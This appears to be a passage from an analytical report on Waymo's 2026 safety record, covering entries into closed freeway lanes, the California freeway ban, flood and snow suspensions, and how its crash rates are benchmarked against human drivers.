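The reported entries into closed lanes started again on 1 October, two months after passengers returned. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had coned off.

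Press accounts differ on whether the best-known of these incidents came before or after that update. Three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and separately a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, driving slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the two events to 5 and 6 November, which would put the Burlingame entry before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week.

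KQED's timing fits the filing better. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, and separately places the Burlingame entry one day before the traffic break. The Burlingame entry and the traffic break therefore most likely happened on 9 and 10 November. Even if Potter's dates are right, the filing records three entries after the update.

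Those three entries don't prove that the November software failed. The June software took 13 days to reach every car, and if Waymo also released the November software in stages, some or all of the three cars may not have had it yet. The evidence against the June software is stronger because Waymo had installed it on the whole driverless fleet three months before the October entries began.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It said the company's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The agency stressed that cars had done this after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The ban did not apply to Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

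Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said it was evaluating its performance during the pause and that the recent encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter reports that Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

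The recall of 19 November covers 4,488 vehicles, including some with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, which uses different sensors. Wilkins reports that the autumn entries into closed lanes involved both generations. If changing the sensors didn't remove the error, the weakness is probably in how the software interprets a closure or decides to respond to it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the entries happened in unusual circumstances and that it was still working on a remedy. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix, and its cars remained off the freeways.

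### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The filings describe 24 entries into closed lanes or work zones, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. Calculating a rate would require the cars' freeway mileage, which Waymo did not give in the filings or in its public replies.

The rate of closure entries depends heavily on the missing number, the share of miles driven on freeways. The spring entries fell within 38 days. At Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million driverless miles a week, the fleet would have covered some 22 million miles in that time. The cars entered a closure once every 84,000 freeway miles if 5% of those miles were on freeways, or once every 418,000 if 25% were.

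Even freeway mileage would be an imperfect denominator, because a car can enter a closure only if it encounters one. Entering 13 closures in the spring would be a failure rate of 1.3% if the cars approached 1,000 closures, but 26% if they approached only 50. A service that runs mostly by day could also look much better per mile than one with identical software that runs at night, when crews do more roadwork.

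Nobody was hurt in any of the 24 entries, as Waymo replied, but 24 is too few to be very reassuring. By the formula for crash-free miles, 24 entries without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per entry. That limit assumes the entries were independent, which they weren't, because 15 of them happened on three days. If each day counts as one trial, there were at most 12 trials, and the limit rises to about 22% or more.

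### Could a bigger fleet explain it?

Fleet growth would not by itself produce the jump in Waymo's first freeway filing, which lists no entries in the first five months of public freeway service, then thirteen in less than six weeks. Waymo's fleet grew 24%, from 3,067 vehicles in November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), to 3,791 the following April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The filing also mentions "other events" without describing them, so there may have been earlier ones.

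Growth doesn't explain the autumn any better. The two freeway recalls suggest growth of 16% between June and November, part of which may come from including the newer system, but entries per day fell by about 20%, from 0.34 in the spring period to 0.28 in the autumn period. Both periods begin and end with an entry, which makes the daily figures higher than they would be over a whole season, but the effect is similar for both.

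Freeway driving can grow much faster than the fleet, which weakens this comparison. Waymo halted freeway rides in four areas in May and in five in November, so it had apparently added Austin in between. MyNewsLA reports that Waymo's Los Angeles service had also spread to Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine. Trips between such distant places are likely to use freeways.

The June remedy may have helped, but it probably didn't come close to solving the problem. If it had prevented 90% of entries, the cars would have had to meet about eight times as many closures per day as in the spring for 11 entries to occur in 40 days, which seems unlikely. If it had prevented only half, they would have had to meet about 1.6 times as many, which is quite plausible.

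### Several cars, one mistake

Near Burlingame, three cars entered the same closure. Waymo doesn't say in its filing whether the five Phoenix cars all went wrong at one site on 19 April, or whether the seven Bay Area cars did on 18 May. Both seem likely, because the cars in each group went wrong on the same day and in the same way.

Koopman's point about shared software applies here. When one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to repeat the error until someone intervenes or the traffic changes, whereas a human driver will usually read the cones correctly even if the previous driver did not. Once one robotaxi has entered a closure, road workers there are therefore more likely to encounter a second.

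Once a fleet operator notices that one car has entered a closed stretch of road, it could keep all its other cars out within seconds, which human drivers can't do for each other. Waymo's seven entries in one day in May suggest that it was slow to notice or couldn't act quickly. Better closure maps and more help from remote staff could greatly reduce such clusters, even if the software still misread the first closure it met.

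### Why years of testing didn't catch it

A supervised test can hide this kind of failure because a trained specialist who sees cones ahead will steer away before the car reaches them. Waymo's simulations of such takeovers in its early Phoenix driving checked whether the car would have hit anything, and a car that enters an empty closed lane would pass that check. Waymo may have used stricter checks on freeways, but with only a collision check, a company could get reassuring results over millions of miles and still miss an error that doesn't immediately cause a crash.

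In the traffic break on Interstate 280, as in the closures, people had temporarily changed the rules of the road, with cones or patrol cars, and the Waymo carried on as if the usual rules applied. Rivers reports that during the traffic break, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Freeway lanes, speeds and traffic are so regular that a system can drive well for a long time by relying on them, but this regularity also gives it little practice with exceptions.

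### Shrinking the domain as a repair

In April and May, Waymo began by restricting where its cars could drive. In the autumn, it updated its software first and paused freeway rides in its other markets only after California had barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. In its letter about the first recall, NHTSA describes the interim measure as a change in the scope of operations. Waymo responded to its flood recall in the same way, tightening weather limits while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

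This is good safety practice, because a company that can remove a road type from 4,488 cars at once can protect people long before its engineers understand the fault. But the safety record will then improve even if nobody has fixed anything, since cars that are off the freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. In the earlier risk equation, the failures have moved from $r_{\text{in}}$ to $r_{\text{out}}$, so they won't show up in driverless miles.

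Outsiders rarely know why a robotaxi's operating limits exist, but they do for freeways. Waymo had permission, cars and paying customers for freeway trips until its cars made errors that it could not yet prevent. California then barred it from freeways, and the company withdrew from them elsewhere. The strong competence reading is therefore wrong for freeways in late 2026.

It is harder to choose between the other two readings, avoidance and local adaptation. Avoidance predicts that new failures would appear after the boundary moved, that they would recur after repairs, and that the old restriction would come back, all of which happened. But a year is a short time for a new road type, and local adaptation could take a few failed repairs before one works. If Waymo returns to freeways and its cars stop entering closures despite still encountering many, local adaptation will be the better explanation.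 A third withdrawal for the same reason would favour avoidance.

The California DMV's conditions for return could produce the relevant evidence. Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain. The agency has set no deadline for its decision. The most useful figures would be how many closures the cars approached in supervised tests and what share they would have handled correctly without the specialist or advance notice on the map. If Waymo shows only that its cars now rarely enter closures, it may just have become better at routing them around roadworks.

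## Floods, storms and snow

A company can't choose when a street in its service area floods the way it can choose when to open a freeway. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo suspended service in one or more cities at least four times because of storms. In the same period, a flood swept away one of its cars, and the company began carrying passengers in its first city with long snowy winters.

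### What "works in rain" leaves open

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), Waymo wrote that its system already handled "rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". Each of these terms covers many conditions. Rain may mean drops in the air, a film of water on the road, spray from a truck or a stream running across the street, and a car that can drive in drizzle may still fail to handle the stream.

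Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Raindrops, fog and snowflakes scatter the pulses, so lidar picks up false echoes and loses range. Fog washes out a camera's picture, and slush on the lens can block part of it. Radar passes through rain, fog and snow fairly well but gives a much coarser image. Poor visibility limits safe speed. If a car on a wet road can recognise a stopped vehicle only 50 metres ahead, it has to stay below about 35 mph, according to the stopping-distance formula used earlier for freeways.

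Snow also hides lane lines. A car with a detailed map can use buildings and poles to locate the lane, but that may be the wrong place to drive, because ploughed snow narrows the street and other drivers follow the ruts.

The same formula shows how much grip matters. The braking rates below are rough assumptions, and the reaction time is again half a second.

| Surface | Braking | Stopping distance from 30 mph | From 45 mph |
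|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s² | 25 m | 51 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 37 m | 78 m |
| Packed snow | 2 m/s² | 52 m | 111 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 97 m | 212 m |

A car can drive no faster than about 15 mph if it has to stop on ice within 25 metres. Ice can look like wet asphalt, so the system may detect it only when the wheels slip.

The danger of floodwater depends mostly on its depth, which none of the three sensors measures directly when the water is muddy. About a foot of fast-moving water can carry off a small car. In principle, software could estimate the depth by comparing the waterline with the road height stored in its map, but the estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed the road away.

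### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but still drove into the water. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. The system detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a test of flood detection alone could have missed the fault.

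Waymo left the cause blank in its filing, but the defect concerned faster roads, which suggests one possible explanation. A car that stops in a lane where traffic moves at 40 mph may get hit from behind, so engineers have good reason to make the software less likely to stop there. If the software gave that risk too much weight, the failure would resemble the one on freeways, where Waymo suspected that its cars had prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a closed lane.

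Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, which was also when it first restricted freeway driving. It used weather-related controls on operations and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might encounter flooding on a faster road. These limits applied to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall, which included fifth- and sixth-generation cars. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall four days later.

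The interim remedy made the cars less likely to meet a flood on a fast road, but it didn't improve how they responded to water, so a car that met a flood could still drive into it. In a letter to Waymo on 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to the trade newspaper Transport Topics. It does not appear to have announced a final remedy by early December.

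### Floods after the recall

On 20 May, a month after the interim limits took effect, flooding stranded another empty car, this time in Atlanta. Waymo paused service there the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was updating its software for detecting flooded roads and had also paused service in Dallas and Houston because of the forecast.

Press accounts differ on how many cities the pause reached, probably because it grew over several days. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* puts the number at five, and AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* doesn't mention Nashville. The six cities in the Miami Herald list were more than half of the 11 metropolitan areas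 where Waymo was carrying the public, and all six were among the eight it had added since the start of 2025.

The Atlanta incident shows that Waymo's problem with floods was wider than the defect it had described to NHTSA. It doesn't clearly show that the interim remedy failed, because the remedy covered only faster roads and the car may have been on a slower one.

On 18 November, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole Streets. In *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, Barmann (2026) quotes a complaint from the woman who filmed the car that it was blocking the shallowest flooded lane. Another Waymo passenger had spent an hour and a half trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

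Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. It paused the service at about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the Oak Street video. Five days later, it paused service before the next storms arrived.

| Date | Place | What happened | When Waymo paused service |
|---|---|---|---|
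| 25 December 2025 | Bay Area | Flash flood warning | After the warning |
| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio | Empty car drives into a flood | Tightened operating limits the same day |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Flood strands an empty car | The next day |
| May 2026 | Nashville and four Texas cities | More storms forecast | Largely as a precaution |
| 18 November 2026 | Bay Area | Cars stop at flooded streets and block traffic | After cars had stalled |
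| 23 November 2026 | Bay Area | Storms and very high tides forecast | Before the storms |

The December row comes from KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, which also reports that service later resumed.

### Stopping too late and stopping too soon

The San Antonio car drove into water it should have stopped for. The Oak Street car may have made the opposite mistake and stopped at water it could have crossed. If software can't judge depth well, engineers have to choose how likely it must be that the water is shallow before the car drives on. A stricter standard keeps more cars out of deep water but leaves more of them blocking passable lanes. Reducing both errors requires better depth estimates.

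The November stops don't prove that Waymo made its software more cautious after the recall. The defect concerned faster roads, and the cars may always have stopped for water on slower streets like Oak.

Stopping was probably the less dangerous mistake for anyone inside the car. Barmann reports that at about 10:35 that morning, firefighters had to rescue two people from cars stuck in floodwater elsewhere in San Francisco. Human drivers do misjudge floods. But *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams, which can delay fire engines during a flood.

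The storm also affected many cars at once, as the San Francisco blackout had, so an early pause is more valuable than it would seem from the risk to any one car.

Waymo told California in August 2026 that its intended domain included all rain and fog. Three months later it stopped carrying passengers in the Bay Area because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The statement and the suspension are compatible if the domain includes heavy rain but excludes the standing water it leaves behind. But in a city with blocked drains, heavy rain causes flooding, so a service that must avoid standing water may also have to stop in heavy rain.

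### Waymo's route to snow

In its October 2025 post, Waymo describes four steps towards driving in snow:

1. **Understand the conditions.** Waymo distinguishes light dustings, whiteouts, slush, icy patches and snow piled along the roadside. It had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
2. **Design for them.** The sixth-generation system has heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep its sensors clear. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Cars also share what they learn about road conditions with the rest of the fleet in the city.
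3. **Validate the system.** Waymo combines road tests with simulation and practises losing traction on ice at closed tracks.
4. **Expand the service.** Waymo sets guidelines for when cars may operate in each place, but the post gives no limits for snowfall, visibility or grip.

The heated sensors address a simple problem that could force a car to pull over. Recognising ice and adjusting to it are harder, and the post contains no error rates for either task.

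The mileage is also small for proving safety. Even 50,000 snowy miles without a crash, which Waymo doesn't claim, would show with 95% confidence only that the system crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles. That limit is about 30 times the human crash rate in all conditions, and people probably don't crash 30 times as often in snow. Since Waymo had no driverless service in those snowy places, specialists were presumably on board to prevent crashes.

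Waymo expects its driving skills to transfer, and says the same system that drives in foggy San Francisco can drive in snowy Denver. But its plan involves collecting snow data, adding abilities to its models and testing them separately, much as the local adaptation reading predicts for a new condition.

### Denver, Detroit and other cold cities

Denver is the first city with long snowy winters where Waymo carries the public. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's new sixth-generation vehicle, the Ojai, had been carrying employees there for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside. Quartz reports that Waymo designed its sixth-generation system with snowier roads in mind.

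Selected members of the public could ride with Waymo in Denver from 1 September 2026, with others joining gradually (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Denver still had a waiting list in November. Driverless operation there began only in the summer, so Waymo's cars had a specialist behind the wheel in Denver in the winter of 2025–26. The winter that began in late 2026 is the first in which Waymo could carry passengers through Denver snow without a specialist behind the wheel.

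It was still unclear in early December 2026 whether it had done so. The closest thing to a public rule is Waymo's statement to California in August that it would not allow driverless operation when snow or ice was widespread on the road. Waymo didn't define "widespread", but the rule would allow rides through flurries over wet asphalt, and perhaps past an icy patch in the shade. Service would stop when snow covered most streets and could resume after ploughs or the sun had cleared them. Denver may have its own limits.

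Denver's snow often melts within days, so Waymo could serve the city through most of a winter while suspending service during every major snowfall. A March headline about a successful first winter would therefore be weak evidence that its cars can handle snow, unless the report included the number of miles driven on it.

Snow tends to stay on the ground longer in Detroit, where Waymo was still only testing in November. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes the coming winter as a test for both Waymo and Tesla. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone. If both companies drove the same streets in the same storms and published their results, comparing them could suggest how much Waymo's lidar and radar help in snow, although the companies' software differs too.

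Waymo also listed Washington, D.C., among the snowy cities where its operations were growing in 2025, but it was not carrying the public there by November 2026. So it has not shown anywhere that it can run a regular driverless service on snow-covered streets. The company is working on the problem through tests with specialists, but its published results don't show how well the cars would have driven alone.

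### What a suspension does to the record

When Waymo suspends service, its cars avoid the miles on which they were most likely to have trouble. As with the withdrawal from freeways, this lowers the crash rate per mile even if the software stays the same. The earlier risk equation gives the size of the effect, with calm weather as inside the domain and storms as outside it. If storms account for 3% of a service's miles and are ten times as risky for the robotaxi as calm weather, its full risk is 1.27 times its calm-weather risk, and suspending service in every storm lowers the recorded crash rate by 21%.

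This effect can't easily explain a large advantage over human drivers. Suppose the robotaxi's relative crash risk per mile is 1 in calm weather, while a human's is 5 in calm weather and 10 in storms. Without suspensions, the robotaxi would have 75% fewer crashes per mile than humans. With suspensions, it would appear to have 81% fewer if the human figure still included storms. The robotaxi would have to be about 14 times as dangerous as a human in storms to lose its overall advantage.

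In a city where snow and storms account for 15% of miles, the robotaxi would lose its safety advantage if it were only about 3.3 times as dangerous as a human driver in that weather. If a service stops in bad weather, a good overall crash rate is therefore weaker evidence of its general safety in Detroit than in Phoenix.

Suspending service can still be the right decision. A company that doesn't know how its cars will perform on ice shouldn't test them with passengers aboard. Keeping the cars at the depot also prevents them from blocking ambulances. San Francisco's mayor welcomed the suspension on 23 November, as the city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel.

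Some riders will still travel when service is suspended. If they switch to human drivers who are more dangerous in the storm than the robotaxi would have been, the suspension could cause more crashes than it prevents. A suspension may also last longer than the dangerous weather. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the November pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, while the mayor was advising people to use Monday for errands and holiday travel before the worst of the flooding. Waymo may have stopped early because waiting had gone badly the week before.

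### What to measure

Fleet availability over a season could be one useful statistic. Waymo claimed 99.4% for the Californian winter of 2022–23, which would allow 13 hours of downtime in a 90-day season. A pause like the one on 18 November 2026, which lasted from about 11 a.m. through the rest of the day, would use up all 13 hours.

Even an accurate availability figure could mislead, because an hour of downtime in a storm matters more than one at 4 a.m. on a dry night. Waymo says that people need reliable transport most in winter. Running fewer cars or closing individual streets can also reduce service without counting as a pause.

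To judge how well the cars handle bad weather, outsiders would need these figures for each city:

- The hours when service was fully open, restricted or suspended, with the weather and the reason for each restriction.
- Driverless miles by condition, with separate totals for heavy rain, standing water, falling snow, snow-covered roads and ice.
- Crashes, stalls and requests for remote assistance in each of those conditions.
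- The number of trips that human-driven taxis and ride-hailing cars completed during Waymo's suspensions.

The last figure would help separate storms that stopped everyone from storms that stopped only robotaxis. If human-driven services had also shut down, Waymo's absence would be little evidence about its software, but if they had run normally, it would suggest a limit of Waymo's cars or unusual caution by the company.

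Test drives with trained specialists behind the wheel could help distinguish between these readings. During a suspension, Waymo could send out a few cars when roads were safe enough and record what the software would have done without the specialists' help. If it made few mistakes, that would suggest the company could relax its limits. Mistakes that were still common after several winters of fixes would favour the avoidance reading.

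## Crash rates inside the domain compared with human drivers

In the five metropolitan areas where Waymo has published comparisons, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles there with no human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance there would have had about 1,020 injury crashes. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. They had three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected from human drivers.

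Waymo's (2026) results through March, which cover about 220 million miles, were almost the same. Serious crashes were 94% lower, and injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag were each 82% lower. These are the best measurements of $r_{\text{in}}$ that any robotaxi company has published. But Waymo can count only its own crashes and has to estimate how many human drivers would have had, so the percentages depend on how accurate that estimate is.

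### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

For most of this period, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while police records contain only the human crashes that somebody reported. A raw comparison would make the robotaxis look much too dangerous. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbags, which both sets of records capture fairly well. Its researchers described the basic method in Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash*, and it works as follows:

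1. They collect police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so anyone who compared Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.
3. They raise the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Dividing by 0.68 raises the rate by 47%. They don't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbags.
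4. They weight the human rate in each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed the weighting. If $h_i$ is the human crash rate in area $i$, and $s_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area, the benchmark is

$$B = \sum_i s_i h_i$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi service that drives 70% of its miles downtown should instead be compared with 4.8, the human rate for that mix of miles. If the service's own rate is 2, it is 58% below the weighted human rate but only 29% below the citywide one.

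Without the underreporting correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so most of the reduction does not depend on the correction. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate of underreporting may not fit each city.

### Freeways, weather and time of day

The benchmark covers only surface streets. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human crash rates for freeways, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to make the comparison. Its headline percentages therefore don't cover freeways, from which it withdrew in November 2026.

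Waymo doesn't adjust for weather separately, so suspending service in storms still makes its record look slightly better than it should. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow, so Waymo will need new evidence for Denver.

Time of day probably biases the result the other way. People crash more often per mile late at night, but the traffic counts that Waymo uses are annual averages and can't be split by hour. If robotaxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars do, the human benchmark is too low. In July, Waymo (2026) announced studies that combine crash records with much more detailed traffic data, including one by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues on whether time of day and day of week matter when comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of humans.

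Location affects the comparison far more than any of these details. Drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reported by Autonomous Vehicle International. If the benchmark is the national average, the same robotaxi could look much safer than human drivers in one city and only about as safe in another.

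### Results by city

The rates below run through June 2026. The expected and actual numbers of serious crashes are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human benchmark | Difference | Serious crashes expected from humans | Serious crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 9.5 | 1 |
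| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 1.9 | 0 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 58 | 3 |

Waymo's March results also imply three serious crashes, so it apparently recorded no new ones in the following three months. That count could still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publishing.

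Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. This is consistent with RAND's estimate that such a comparison would require at least 275 million miles without a death.

The table covers only Waymo, and it leaves out six other areas where the company was already carrying public riders in June, including Miami, Dallas and Houston. Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it can compare only the mix of crash types, not crash rates.

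### Checks by insurers

Waymo's employees designed its benchmark, although journals have reviewed the method and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, checked the result in a different way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi and test-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

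Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

The San Francisco results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The underreporting correction explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. The IIHS comparison therefore disadvantages Waymo in San Francisco, but it still gives Waymo 76% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure of 90% may be too high, but its advantage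 is large under either method.

Some of that advantage arises because nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody on board to be hurt. If those crashes had injured people as often as the ones with passengers did, the 81% reduction would shrink to roughly 74%. Airbags are a useful check because they deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo had 95% fewer crashes that set off its own cars' airbags than the human benchmark.

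Insurance claims data don't depend on police reports. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. These claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, they were 86% and 90% lower. The study isn't fully independent because Waymo took part, but liability claims also give some indication of fault, which raw crash counts don't.

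### Atlanta as a test of transfer

Atlanta is the newest city in the comparison, so it is the best test of whether the safety record transfers to new cities. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million driverless miles there. It reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no serious crashes, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

The absence of serious crashes proves little. If serious crashes happen independently at a rate that produces 1.2 of them on average over that distance, the chance of seeing none is

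$$P(0) = e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$$

A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would also have had no serious crashes about 30% of the time. By June, the number expected in Atlanta at the human rate had risen to 1.9, and Waymo still had none, which would happen about 15% of the time at that rate. At 95% confidence, Waymo's serious-crash rate could still be up to 1.6 times the human rate. Waymo would need to reach about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash to rule out the human rate.

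Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 15 across the three cities, and the chance of seeing none at that rate is less than one in a million. But two thirds of those expected crashes are in Los Angeles, so the total mostly shows that Waymo is safe there.

The injury crashes are much stronger evidence about Atlanta itself. The published rates imply about five through March, compared with about 35 expected for human drivers, and seven through June, compared with about 55. Neither luck nor a modest error in the benchmark can plausibly explain a gap that large.

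Atlanta's result is evidence against the avoidance reading, at least for a move to another warm American city. It doesn't distinguish the competence reading from local adaptation, because Waymo prepared the city before removing the human driver, so the driverless record begins only after that work. If local adaptation were still under way, the early crash rate should be higher than elsewhere. Waymo's injury rate in Atlanta is higher, at 0.81 per million miles compared with 0.67 overall, but with only seven crashes the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 1.67.

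Early crash rates can be misleading, as they were in Austin. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two studies measure different things, but the early figure did not mean that Waymo's driving had failed to transfer to Austin.

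Insurers have to set a price for a new city before it has any record. Jang built a statistical model that uses data from the cities most similar in their roads, population and human crashes. Its exact rates depend on a rough division of Waymo's mileage among cities, but the width of its uncertainty ranges is still informative. The top of the model's 95% range is 19 times the bottom for Denver, 58 times for Boston and about 250 times for Miami. In Jang's simulations, a single test needed about twelve cities to show reliably that this measure of similarity improved the predictions.

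### Is the domain simply easy?

According to Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is only 1.2 times as high in San Francisco. This small increase where driving is harder suggests that easy streets don't explain Waymo's low crash rates. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, also considers the consistency across cities an important part of the evidence.

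The types of crash support the same conclusion. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. No operator can avoid intersections and pedestrians in a city centre. Waymo's advantage is smallest for rear-end crashes, of which it had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, another driver hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, so better software could prevent only some of them.

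Cruise is a useful comparison for Waymo because it drove in San Francisco on much the same streets and under much the same rules. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares both companies' driverless cars with human Uber drivers in the city. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise crashed significantly more often. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, but the results suggest that choosing the right streets and hours isn't enough to produce a low crash rate.

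Some of the 96% reduction at intersections, however, could come from avoiding the worst turns. Waymo matches the human drivers in its comparison by area, although Quartz (2026) describes them as travelling identical routes. If Waymo's software replaces a dangerous left turn with three right ones, as it sometimes did in its early Phoenix service, the human benchmark for that area still includes everyone who crashed while turning left. Waymo could test this by publishing how its cars perform at the intersections where people crash most.

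Speed may also matter, because serious injuries are less likely at lower speeds. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, however, so they couldn't calculate how much of the difference between Waymo and human drivers speed explains. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) covers a wider set of 1,477 automated-vehicle crashes, which also typically happened where speed limits were low (25 to 35 mph), and mostly on dry roads in clear weather.

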